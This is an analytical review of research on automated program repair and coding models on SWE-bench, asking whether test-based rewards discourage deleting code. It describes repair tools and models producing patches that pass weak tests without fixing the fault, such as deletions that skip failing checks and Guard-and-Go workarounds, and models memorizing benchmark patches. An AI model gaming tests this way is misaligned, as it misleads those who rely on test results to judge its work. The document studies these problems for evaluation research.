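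Ignoring additions that don't compile makes sense for a coding model, since a capable one seldom uses a variable that doesn't exist. It is harder to justify ignoring deletions that don't compile. If a patch deletes the line that creates a variable but leaves the lines that use it, Java's compiler rejects the program. Python, the language of the SWE-bench tasks, usually starts running the program and raises an error at the first use, so any test that reaches that line fails. Some of the deletions that Harrand and colleagues left out would therefore break tests in Python, and their 78% may understate the risk that a careless deletion breaks something there.

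The same difference in counting affects comparisons between languages. Harrand and colleagues call their 23.9% for Java similar to the 33.9% that Schulte and colleagues found for C. But Schulte and colleagues included programs that failed to compile in their total, and the Java figure is 13% when counted the same way.

About 60% of the deletions that compiled in Petke and colleagues' study passed the tests, nearly three times the rate that Harrand and colleagues found. This is likely in part because Petke and colleagues ran only the tests that their tool had linked to the edited function, typically a single test, while Harrand and colleagues ran each library's whole suite. Petke and colleagues therefore missed damage that showed up only in other tests, as can happen under SWE-bench's grading. Deletion may not have been riskier than other edits in their study, since about 65% of the programs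 that compiled passed across all kinds of statement edit, only slightly more than for deletions.

Petke and colleagues also tried every possible single-statement deletion in the functions they had selected, 24,396 in all. The share that passed the tests ranged from 22% to 82% across projects. The highest rate came from Arthas, a diagnostic tool in which only three functions qualified, each linked to one test. With so few tests, a high pass rate is weak evidence that the deleted code was unnecessary.

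### Edits that nobody aimed

All these experiments began with programs that already passed their tests, and none of the edits was meant as a repair. The results therefore estimate the chance of breaking something, but not of fixing a reported fault. They may also exaggerate the safety of additions. Many of the programs that Harrand and colleagues added code to kept passing their tests because the new code did nothing. Useful additions have to change the program's behavior somewhere, so they have more chances to break a test.

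A model also chooses what to delete, so it can look for duplicate checks and unused functions, which are safer to remove than a random statement. But bug reports often point to code that other parts of the program rely on, where deletion may be riskier than average. The random experiments don't show which effect is larger.

A random deletion also almost never comes with the other changes needed to make it work, such as the adjusted callers in the path-cleaning example. When Petke and colleagues applied five random statement edits instead of one, the pass rate fell from 12–34%, depending on the project, to 2–6%.

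Occasionally one random edit repaired the damage from another. Among 11,259 passing patches with several edits, 2,344 broke the program at some point before a later edit fixed it. Many of these fixes just undid the earlier change. In OpenNLP, a text-processing library, one patch deleted the line that created a variable, so the program no longer compiled, and a later edit happened to delete the only line that used it. A programmer removing the variable would have deleted both lines together.

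Random edits therefore support the claim that deleting code is more likely than adding it to break tests, but mainly for careless deletions in programs with reasonably thorough tests. They are much weaker evidence about deletions by an author who has read the surrounding code. Automatic repair tools such as GenProg and Kali, which apply similarly simple edits to programs with a failing test, provide evidence about how often a deletion passes the tests and is accepted as a fix.

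## Repair tools that passed weak tests by deleting code

Before language models could write patches, researchers built tools that repaired programs by trial and error. A patch succeeded if it passed every test, much as it does for a coding model today. In the best-known evaluation, most of the successful patches removed functionality, whereas we would expect mostly additions if deletions were always riskier.

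### Generate-and-validate repair

Generate-and-validate repair starts with a program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. The tool estimates where the fault is, usually by finding statements that run in failing tests but in few passing ones. It makes a small edit there, runs the tests and keeps the edit if they all pass. Otherwise it tries another. The tests are its only information about what the program should do, so it can find plausible patches, meaning ones that pass every test, but can't determine which of them are correct.

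GenProg, an early and influential tool of this kind, uses genetic programming to repair code. It can delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with a copy of another, but it can't write a statement that the program doesn't already contain. It combines these edits into larger patches and scores each patch by the number of tests it passes.

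GenProg's test score does little to guide its search, because most of the bugs in its main evaluation had only one failing test. The unpatched program already passed all the others, so a partial repair scored no higher. RSRepair, a variant that searches at random, reportedly needed fewer attempts than GenProg.

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight large open-source projects.

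### What the patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked GenProg's patches and those from RSRepair and AE, an extension of GenProg that tries every one-edit patch in turn. For 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had patched, no patch produced the right output even on the tests that GenProg had used. Many test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The scripts that tested the programming language PHP were themselves run by the patched copy of PHP, and Qi and colleagues show in their conference slides that GenProg had accepted a patch that made PHP quit immediately.

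GenProg had 110 plausible patches left, covering 18 defects. Only five of the patches were correct, and they covered two defects. Of the 110, 104 had the same effect as making a single deletion or inserting a single return or exit command. Some defects count more than once in the 110 because GenProg ran ten times on each defect. Counted by defect instead of by patch, the 104 out of 110 becomes 14 out of 18.

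GenProg's two correct patches also removed code. One removed an obsolete check from a PHP function that compares strings. The other removed Python's support for two-digit years, a feature Python's developers had decided to drop. It was one of 36 "defects", out of 105, that were deliberate changes rather than faults.

Some of the incorrect deletions did serious damage. In libtiff, an image library, a safety check sometimes rejected valid input. The patches removed the check and reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

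Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The added tests were written to reject the old patches, but GenProg also failed to find replacements. It therefore favored deletion partly because it often had no correct statement to add when a repair needed one.

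### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how well a tool could do by removal alone. Kali can delete a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert a return that ends a function early. In a thesis with the same title as the paper, Qi (2015) explains that Kali ranks statements first by how many failing tests run them, then by how few passing tests do, and tries its edits on the top 500.

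| Tool | Defects tried | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the more elaborate tools and tried fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, while the others appear to have tried tens of thousands. For 13 of the 24 defects where Kali produced only incorrect patches, at least one patch changed the same line as the developer patch, so removing code often located the fault even when it didn't fix it correctly.

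However, "removing functionality" also includes edits that leave the code in place. Kali disabled Python's two-digit years by adding "and false" to the condition that guarded the feature, while the developer patch deleted all 25 lines. The two programs behave identically, but Kali's patch changed only one of those lines, so its deletion recall is 4%. This resembles Guard-and-Go in form because the old code stays but never runs.

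A later tool, SPR, can write new conditions, and it often removed functionality by adding code. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) examined 28 SPR patches that passed the tests but were incorrect. About 11 added a condition that can never be true, and only three deleted an if-statement. The results from these tools show that patches that stop code from running can pass weak tests, but not that weak tests favor deleting the code from the file.

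### A patch to a help message

A bug in Commons CLI, a Java library for command-line programs, shows how an incorrect deletion can pass. The library prints help text that lists a program's options. If an option takes a value, the name of the value appears in angle brackets, as in `<file>`. In simplified form, the code is:

```java
if (option.takesValue() && option.valueName() != null) {
    help.append(" <" + option.valueName() + ">");
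}
```

The condition excludes a missing name but not an empty one, so an option with an empty name gets a stray pair of brackets. The developer patch changes the condition to exclude empty names too. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026) report in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* that a search-based repair tool instead deleted the line inside the braces. The help text then never shows a value's name, but every test passes because none checks that the line works for an ordinary name.

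One more test would have been enough to reject the deletion:

| Test | Original code | Developer patch | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty name gives no brackets | fails | passes | passes |
| `file` gives `<file>` (missing from the suite) | passes | passes | fails |

An incorrect deletion like this passes only if the failing test accepts the absence of the faulty behavior and the passing tests don't depend on the deleted code. The first condition gives a high *f*, the chance of fixing the reported fault, and the second gives a high *s*, the chance of leaving the passing tests intact. Qi and colleagues found that it was common for a test to expose a fault in a feature that no other test used, and for the patch to remove that feature.

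Kali's ranking steers it towards such code, which helps explain how it could succeed even though most random deletions in well-tested Java libraries break something. Deletions are also easy to find by search. A program with 1,000 statements has 1,000 possible single-statement deletions, but up to a million ways to copy one statement next to another. If both a deletion and an addition would pass the tests, a tool that tries edits blindly will probably find the deletion first.

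The incentive can thus point either way, depending on what the tests check. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) offers some further support. For most projects in the study, the search typically found hundreds of times as many plausible patches as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times as many. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other project, the ratio was only in the tens. The counts include all kinds of patches, though, and PHP differs from the other projects in more than its tests.

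### How often a deletion passes

Krafczyk and Schmid studied 655 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs, after excluding those whose tests gave inconsistent results. For each bug, they deleted up to 300 suspicious statements, one at a time. For 69 bugs, or 10.5%, at least one deletion passed every test. The developer's patch consisted entirely of deletions for only 10 of those bugs, so the passing deletion was very likely incorrect for the other 59. Earlier results depended heavily on such bugs, which account for 12 of the 31 bugs with reliable tests that jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, had patched.

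Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, studied failures from everyday development instead of a selected set of bugs. They started with failed builds, which are automatic attempts to compile and test a project after a change, kept 1,918 in which exactly one test failed or crashed, and ran a Java version of Kali on each.

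The tool found a passing removal for only 52 builds, or 2.7%, compared with 26% of the defects in Kali's original evaluation. Ginelli and colleagues attribute the higher rates in earlier work to small datasets and the way researchers had selected the bugs. In only two of the 52 builds was a removal equivalent to the developer's fix. They traced the other 50 to problems in the tests:

| Why the incorrect removal passed | Builds |
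|---|---|
| The tests did not check enough of the program's behavior | 24 |
| The failing test passed or failed unpredictably | 11 |
| The test itself was wrong | 9 |
| The removal stopped the failing check from running | 6 |

In one of the last six, a test checked a data record's "priority" field only if the record had one. Removing the line that added the field made the test skip the check and pass. In one of the nine builds with a wrong test, a developer had made the program trim its output but hadn't updated the test to match. The removal undid that change.

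In the 11 builds with unpredictable tests, the removal had nothing to do with the result. Excluding those, a removal made the tests pass in about 2% of all the builds. In ordinary development, a simple removal seldom passes the tests, and when it does, it is usually incorrect. But neither this study nor Krafczyk and Schmid's tried additions on the same bugs, so they don't show whether removals or additions would have passed more often.

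Repair researchers responded to such patches by restricting deletion. Tan and colleagues proposed seven rules for rejecting suspicious patches, five of which forbid deleting certain kinds of code, such as if-statements and loops. Because deletion is sometimes right, these rules can also reject correct patches. When *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) applied the rules to another repair tool, the tool ranked up to 27.8% more correct patches first but lost up to 9.3% of the correct patches.

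### Current benchmarks and language models

A fail-to-pass test on SWE-bench usually requires the program to do something new, which deleting code rarely achieves. Ginelli and colleagues found a similar pattern among crashes. Deleting code passed the tests in 9 of 124 builds that crashed because the program tried to use a missing object, since removing the use also removes the crash. It passed in only 1 of 241 builds that crashed because the program called a function at the wrong time. Fixing those crashes usually requires replacing the wrong call with another one.

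Defects4J is probably a better guide to SWE-bench than GenProg's 105 defects, because developers wrote some of the Defects4J tests together with the fix. A wrong deletion might therefore pass on a minority of SWE-bench tasks. The share could be higher, though, because SWE-bench runs only some of each project's test files. Its tests can also accept patches that leave unwanted code in place, so some researchers add checks that are sensitive to deletions.

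Language models are less likely than these tools to make wrong deletions because they can write new code, so they don't run out of additions as GenProg did, and because they choose edits using what they have learned from human programs. Long and Rinard's comparison of SPR with a related tool, Prophet, suggests that even a little of this knowledge helps. In their standard versions, both tools could reach correct patches for 19 of 69 defects. SPR ordered its candidates by hand-written rules, and its first passing patch was correct for 11 defects. Prophet used an ordering learned from successful human patches, and its first passing patch was correct for 15.

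An outcome reward reinforces a wrong deletion that passes the tests, even if the model tries one only occasionally during training. GenProg and Kali start afresh on every bug, so they can't show whether a model would learn to do this regularly.

A few weakly tested tasks wouldn't necessarily reverse the overall incentive. As an invented example, suppose additions pass 60% of the time on every task, while deletions pass 40% of the time on well-tested tasks and 90% on weakly tested ones. If a tenth of the tasks are weakly tested, deletions pass 45% of the time overall, so the reward still favors additions. The two kinds of edit would earn the same average reward only if 40% of the tasks were weakly tested.

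## What models write where developers removed code

GenProg and Kali had few alternatives to removing code, but language models can write new code as easily as they delete it. Comparing the models' patches with the developers' patches for the same tasks shows whether the models add code or delete it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues made this comparison on SWE-bench Verified with five models: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce SAGE. For each model, they took the latest leaderboard submission that used OpenHands, a scaffold (software that lets a model open files and run commands). Using the same scaffold makes the models easier to compare, because a scaffold can affect how a model edits. The submissions date from July to November 2025.

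### How many of the developer's deletions the models made

In 377 of the 500 tasks, the developer patch removes at least one line from a non-test Python file. A line that reappears in the same function, class or module doesn't count, because the developer only moved it. The main comparison uses 254 of these tasks, made up of 197 that all five models solved and 57 that all five failed.

An edited line counts as a deletion, because a patch records the edit as one removal and one addition. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints a Django patch that tightens the rule for valid usernames by changing the end of a search pattern on two lines. The patch therefore counts as deleting two lines, though few programmers would call it a removal. The figures below cover rewriting as well as removal.

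Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated deletion recall for each task and averaged the results, so a task with one removed line counts as much as a task with twenty. A model gets credit only for removing the same line in the same place as the developer. They also calculated deletion precision, the share of the model's deleted lines that the developer also deleted.

| Model | Recall, solved tasks | Precision, solved tasks | Recall, failed tasks | Precision, failed tasks |
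|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% | 47.0% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Even when their patches passed, the models left in place an average of 28% to 35% of the lines that the developer removed in each task. But each model's median recall on the solved tasks was 100%, so it removed all of those lines in at least half of the tasks it solved. In the lowest quarter of solved tasks, recall was at most 20% to 39%, depending on the model.

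Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that every model deletes less than the developer on both solved and failed tasks, but the evidence is stronger for the failed tasks. For each task, recall divided by precision equals the number of lines the model removed divided by the number the developer removed. On the solved tasks, average recall and average precision are within six points of each other for every model. Averages of ratios can mislead, but the models seem to have removed partly different lines rather than far fewer. On the failed tasks, recall is well below precision, as expected if the models deleted too little. Those tasks may also be harder, so low recall may not be why the patches failed.

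On the solved tasks, the models edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4% of the lines that developers removed, and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%. But they removed only 44.6% to 51.6% of the lines themselves. These shares are lower than average recall because they pool all the lines, which gives long deletions more weight, and the models must have reproduced long deletions less completely than short ones.

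Part of the shortfall occurs because the model doesn't edit the right function, class or module, but another 21 to 28 percentage points occur even when it does. Editing one line of a function doesn't prove that the model considered the others, and a model that leaves a line alone may have fixed the fault properly in another way. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at what the models wrote instead.

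### The forms of Guard-and-Go

Ebrahimi and colleagues used another language model, MiniMax-M2.7, to sort 2,358 patches from the five submissions into three groups. The classifier received the issue, the developer's patch and the submitted patch, and it had to support each label with lines from them. Delete-and-Replace patches remove or replace most of the code that the developer removed. Guard-and-Go patches keep that code and add a condition or bypass around it. The remaining patches do neither and address the issue elsewhere.

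In the paper's own example of Guard-and-Go, the developer deleted an obsolete assignment and the model kept it under an `else`. A task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, can show the same contrast in code. When a user put a structured array (one whose entries each have several named fields) into a table, Astropy converted it to a special type. The issue was about stopping that conversion, and the developer deleted the code that did it. OpenAI reprints the patch, which in simplified form is:

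```diff
-if is_structured(data) and not data_is_mixin:
-    data = data.view(NdarrayMixin)
-    data_is_mixin = True
```

Here is an invented Guard-and-Go patch for the same issue:

```diff
-if is_structured(data) and not data_is_mixin:
+if type(data) is np.ndarray:
+    pass    # leave plain arrays as they are
+elif is_structured(data) and not data_is_mixin:
     data = data.view(NdarrayMixin)
     data_is_mixin = True
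```

The new condition catches plain arrays before they reach the old conversion. More specialized arrays, which build on the plain type, still go through it. If the tests use only plain arrays, both patches pass. The second patch removes one of the three lines the developer removed, because it changes `if` to `elif`, so its deletion recall is 33%.

Guard-and-Go accounted for 29.0% of all patches (684 of 2,358) and 29.0% of those that passed (494 of 1,703). Ebrahimi and colleagues derived ten forms of Guard-and-Go from a sample of 30 patches, then used the classifier to label all 684. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and found that the cited lines matched the definitions.

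| Form | What the patch does | Patches | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live fallback | Handles the reported case separately and leaves the old code to handle everything else | 221 | 68.3% |
| Special-case branch | Adds a branch, or loosens a condition, for one kind of input | 95 | 52.6% |
| Check for a missing element | Returns a default value if something the old code needs is absent | 60 | 81.7% |
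| Symptom patch | Suppresses or offsets the fault where it shows up, not where it starts | 51 | 66.7% |
| Exception capture | Catches errors from the old code and returns a default value | 43 | 53.5% |
| Added functionality | Adds new logic or parameters in place of the developer's restructuring | 35 | 74.3% |
| Four rarer forms | | 45 | 82.2% |

The invented Astropy patch is a live fallback, by far the most common form, in which the old code still runs for most inputs, unlike the feature Kali disabled with "and false". Only ten patches redirected execution so that the old code could never run. Anyone who later reads a live fallback has to work out whether the program still needs both paths.

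Exception capture, the habit Karpathy complained about, accounts for only 8% of the patches with an assigned form, and it passed less often than most other forms. Randomly inserted try blocks did well in the Java experiments because they only had to avoid breaking anything. A patch for a reported fault must also produce the right answer, and a default value often isn't right.

The classifier could not match 134 of the Guard-and-Go patches to any form. About 93% of these passed, compared with 67.3% of the patches it matched. Guard-and-Go's overall pass rate therefore depends noticeably on whether the unmatched patches belong in the group.

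Passing Guard-and-Go patches changed more lines than the developer patch in 61.1% of cases. The share ranged from 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.8% for GLM-4.6, so keeping the old code doesn't always produce a larger patch.

### Why the pass rates don't settle the question of break risk

| Group | Patches | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace | 1,197 | 85.2% |
| Guard-and-Go | 684 | 72.2% |
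| Neither | 477 | 39.6% |
| All | 2,358 | 72.2% |

These rates seem to contradict the claim that tests make deleting code riskier than adding it. Patches that removed the developer's target passed 13 percentage points more often than patches that guarded it, and Guard-and-Go patches passed only as often as the average patch. If these rates had held on every task during training, the outcome reward would have trained a model to delete.

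However, the first group contains only deletions that match the developer's. Wrong deletions fall into the other groups, even though they are the ones likely to break tests. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, give an example from packcc, a small project written in C. They asked GPT-4o to add support for an escaped backslash, and it also deleted the code for three other escape sequences, which made the test suite fail. They found deleted code unrelated to the task in only 20 of about 620 patches, all from models that are now old.

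A wrong deletion can also be closely related to the task, such as when a model removes the wrong one of two similar checks. On the tasks that all five models failed, an average of more than half the lines a model removed were lines the developer had kept.

The group that did neither contains 189 passing patches and 288 failing ones. In the extreme case where all the failing ones were wrong deletions and all the passing ones were additions, deletions would pass roughly 69% of the time overall and additions 78%, reversing the order. For deletions to do as badly as Guard-and-Go, about 215 of the 288 failures would have to be wrong deletions, even if none of the passing patches in that group were deletions. That seems like a lot, but the published labels don't rule it out.

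The labels also fit some tasks poorly. Five models could have written at most 1,885 patches for the 377 tasks in which the developer removed a line that counts. So at least 473 of the 2,358 patches are for tasks in which the developer removed no such line, though the developer may have moved lines or changed other kinds of files. In those tasks, there may be nothing for a model to guard or remove.

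The pass rates also don't separate patches that broke a passing test from patches that never fixed the fault. Failing to fix the fault is probably far more common on this benchmark. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes an agent that solved 374 of the 500 tasks. Of its 126 failures, 115 didn't fix the reported fault, 6 broke a pass-to-pass test, and 5 had no result on file. These categories don't overlap, so the six patches that broke a test presumably did fix the fault. That would make *s*, the chance that a patch that fixes the fault also leaves the passing tests intact, 374 out of 380, or 98.4%.

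The agent used tests it had written to help choose each patch from up to eight candidates. This probably filtered out some patches that broke working code, so *s* is likely to be lower for a single attempt. But if *s* was close to this high for the five OpenHands submissions, a 13-point difference must come mainly from *f*, the chance of fixing the fault. The risk of breaking something could then be several times higher for deletions than for guards and still barely affect the pass rates.

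Breaking existing behavior is much more common on other sets of tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. It occurred in roughly half of the failures in *TensorBench*. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, where agents handle a long series of requests on one project, it was the main cause of 28% of all failures. The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases, the newly failing tests included hidden tests for an earlier request in the same series, while in 126 they came only from the original project. SWE-bench Verified consists of single fixes to mature projects, so it is poorly suited to measuring differences in break risk.

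The models may also have chosen deletion mostly on easy tasks. Suppose guards are slightly safer than removals on both easy and hard tasks, passing 92% of the time on easy tasks and 55% on hard ones, compared with 90% and 50% for removals. If 88% of removals but 46% of guards are on easy tasks, removals will pass 85% of the time overall and guards 72%, almost exactly the rates Ebrahimi and colleagues observed.

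A fairer comparison would use only the tasks where some of the five submissions removed the code and others added a guard around it. There are probably many such tasks. Comparing submissions within each task would hold the task constant, though the models would still differ in ability.

### Memorized patches and faulty tests

Models may also have learned some of the developer patches during training. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks. All three could reproduce the developer patch or details of the issue for at least some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that the Astropy patch changes and recited the deleted condition.

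A model that remembers the developer patch will tend to delete the same lines and pass. This raises the pass rate of the Delete-and-Replace group, so that rate doesn't measure how risky it is for a model to delete code it has to work out for itself. Remembering the patch also raises deletion recall, so in unfamiliar code the models may delete even less of what they should. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest recall of the five, but OpenAI did not test the other four for memorization, so the comparison is not very informative.

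Faulty tests also favor copies of the developer patch. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks, ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests check for details of the developer's solution that a correct patch doesn't need. For example, one test file for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation` that isn't mentioned in the issue, so a patch fails unless it creates a function with exactly that name. Such tests may partly explain why only 39.6% of the patches in the third group passed.

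The tests can also penalize restructuring. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the organization runs the benchmark, explains that Epoch AI tells models in its prompt not to modify the tests. Otherwise, a model might restructure the code sensibly and update the tests to match, then fail because the official tests still use a method's old name. Adding a guard avoids this problem because it doesn't change any names. This is a reason to expect restructuring to carry a higher risk of breakage, but Epoch AI gives no figure for how often this failure happens.

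When OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026, it cited faulty tests and memorization and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, instead. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in Pro were broken too. Engineers who reviewed the tasks said the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests checked too little of the requested behavior.

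Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that AI companies still publish scores while acknowledging the problem. For example, a footnote in Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions signs of memorization on some SWE-bench problems. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks, and the SWE-bench website still ranks models on it. High scores matter less for a study of how models edit, which needs only a large set of tasks with developer patches for comparison. Memorization is a more serious problem for such a study because it affects the edits as well as the scores.

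### Adding tests that fail if the code stays

A passing patch that keeps the code the developer removed may be a good alternative, or the tests may have failed to detect a problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues investigated how often the tests would have detected one.

The researchers analyzed 65 of 69 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the developer's changed lines. They ignored blank lines, comments and other trivial deletions, and grouped the rest into units such as a condition, an assignment or a whole `if` block, which left 166 units in 63 tasks. They then used a scoring rule to choose one target unit per task, favoring units that affect which code runs, form a complete block or contain terms from the issue.

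For 39 of the 63 targets, no listed visible test covered the deletion. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote a deletion-sensitive check for 34 of these. For the other five, they found no reliable difference in the program's text before and after the developer patch.

Each check searches the source file for the target lines without running the program. If the same text occurs elsewhere in the file, the check searches only the relevant function or class. Every check had to fail on the original code and pass after the developer patch. Ebrahimi and colleagues then had four newer models attempt the 34 tasks, and graded each patch first with the original tests alone and then with the check added.

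| Model | Passed original tests | Also passed the deletion-sensitive check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
| All | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 of 136 (41.9%) |

Of the 86 attempts that passed the original tests, 29 had kept the code targeted for removal. Each of the four models produced six to eight of these, so the behavior isn't confined to the older submissions or to one company's models.

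The drop is this large partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues left out the 24 targets that the listed tests already covered, where a patch that kept the code would have been more likely to fail anyway. If checks on those 24 tasks had changed no results, the drop across all 58 tasks would have been 12.5 percentage points instead of 21.3. Tasks with so much deletion are also a minority of SWE-bench Verified, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all passing patches leave in code they should have removed.

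Because the checks are based on text, they can also fail a patch that works. The issue describes a fault, usually without specifying which lines to remove. A model might correct the data before it reaches the old code, or keep the old code for inputs it still handles properly, and either patch would fail the check. A patch that rewrote the same unwanted logic with different text might pass. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a gap between passing the tests and meeting an explicit requirement to remove code, not as a count of incorrect repairs. They avoid this ambiguity in a separate benchmark, CanItDelete, where the only task is to delete code.

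The 34 tasks also offer little evidence that break risk is the explanation. Where no graded test runs the target, deleting it can't break one, so training on such tasks wouldn't make a model keep old code more often. If the four models kept these targets out of habit, they must have picked it up elsewhere, perhaps from human code or from training tasks where deletions did break tests. They may also have kept the code out of caution, since they couldn't see the grading tests and so couldn't know that removal was safe.

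Comparing how patches behave would better distinguish harmless leftovers from harmful ones. Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, that generates tests on which a model's patch and the developer patch give different results. On average, 82.7% of the patches for which it found such a test had passed all of the project's own tests, so running the full suite would not have exposed them. A tool like this could find the specialized arrays that the program still converts under the invented Astropy patch. It would not flag leftover code that never runs, which a text-based check would fail. A difference in behavior isn't always a fault, so someone still has to judge which result is right.

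## How large agents' patches are and how many guards they did not need

A patch that keeps old code and routes around it is often longer than necessary, but so is one with unneeded checks, duplicated logic or stray edits. Several studies have measured patch size or counted unneeded precautions, some across many more systems than the five Ebrahimi and colleagues compared. None varied the reward, so they can show whether coding models write the way the claim predicts, but not why.

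### Patch size in 28 systems

*Refine After Generation* (2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developer patches, using only the tasks each system had solved. For each task, Luo, Keung and colleagues divided the size of the system's patch by the size of the developer patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers. The median system made 122% more total changes (lines added plus lines deleted) and 81% more net changes (lines added minus lines deleted).

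The median system also added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through code. A function without branches has one path, and each `if` or loop adds another. In the path-cleaning example, `clean_path` has a complexity of 1. Adding the guard raises it to 2, while deleting the line that drops the slash leaves it at 1. A rise in complexity is therefore a rough sign of added guards, though necessary branches raise it too.

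Neither measure of size works well for fixes that delete code. Suppose a developer deletes ten lines and a model adds a three-line guard instead. The model's patch has 70% fewer total changes. Its net change is +3 against the developer's −10, a ratio of −0.3, which the formula converts to 130% less than the developer's. The figures make most sense for tasks where the developer mainly added code, but those tasks provide the least evidence of whether models are reluctant to delete it.

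Some of the extra lines are also unrelated to the repair, because agents often leave behind tests and scripts they wrote to reproduce the fault. Four systems exceeded the developers' total changes by more than 1,000%, and all four left such edits in roughly 80% or more of the tasks they solved. Five other systems left none, but their patches were still 18% to 98% larger than the developers'. Three of those five added less complexity than the developers did, so extra length is more widespread than extra branching.

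Systems that repeatedly revise a candidate patch made 406% more total changes than the developers on average, compared with 96% more for systems that don't. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks averaged 223% more, and the 12 that solved the fewest averaged 118% more. A few huge patches inflate these averages. If you pick one patch at random from the systems that revise and one from those that don't, the first is larger, relative to the developer's, only about 60% of the time.

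Agents could produce this pattern by retreating from failed deletions, although Goel and colleagues traced little of the unneeded code in passing patches to later revisions. The systems also differ in other ways that correlated with patch size, such as how much of the project they show the model. Instructions to keep the patch small made no visible difference. Systems with an explicit instruction averaged 209% more total changes than the developers, and systems without one averaged 191% more, although some system builders may have added the instruction because their patches were already too long.

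One of the 28 systems, DeepSWE, is a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning on test results. Its patches made 70% more total changes and 21% more net changes than the developers' patches, both below the median. If outcome rewards strongly favored additions, one would expect the opposite, but a single system proves little. DeepSWE also differs from the others in its underlying model and tools. Most of the others run on commercial models such as Claude and GPT, whose makers also use reinforcement learning, so they can't show what agents do without it. DeepSWE's model may also have written even shorter patches before the training.

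### Shortening patches that already pass

If cutting code out of a working program is risky, shortening a passing patch should often make it fail. Luo, Keung and colleagues tried shortening patches from four systems. In one version, they gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet the issue, the relevant code and the patch, and asked it for a more concise patch. In another, they used a "refiner", a smaller model (Qwen 3.5 27B) that they had trained to shorten patches.

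| Source of patches | Tasks solved originally | Solved after prompting | Solved after the refiner | Passing patches the refiner broke | Failing patches the refiner fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 215 | 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 303 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | 354 | 310 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 330 | 363 | 19 | 23 |

With prompting, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks, a drop of 8% to 15%. The paper's abstract reports a loss of 49 to 217 tasks for all the methods it compares with the refiner, but in the detailed results that range applies only to three methods other than prompting.

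Those three methods are weaker tests of shortening. One is meant to split a patch into parts with separate purposes, but it often discarded code that the fix needed. It also didn't shorten patches reliably. On SWE-agent's tasks, the patches that still passed were larger on average than the originals. The other two methods wrote new patches without being given the old ones, and they had been trained only on single functions. Their losses probably reflect weaker repair more than the danger of cutting code.

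Even the prompting result is an imperfect test of break risk. Most of the excess in a long patch is code the patch added, rather than code the project already relied on. Cutting an added line restores the original program at that point, so the reported fault may return while every old test still passes. The results count only solved tasks, so the losses could come from patches that no longer fix the fault (a lower *f*), break other tests (a lower *s*), or both. The comparison also didn't include a model lengthening the patches, so some losses might come from rewriting a working patch in any way.

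The refiner cut more than prompting did on all four systems. On average, it reduced total changes from 242% above the developers' to 4% above, and three of the four systems solved more tasks. In one patch it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a loop, and in another it removed a redundant branch and kept the essential edit.

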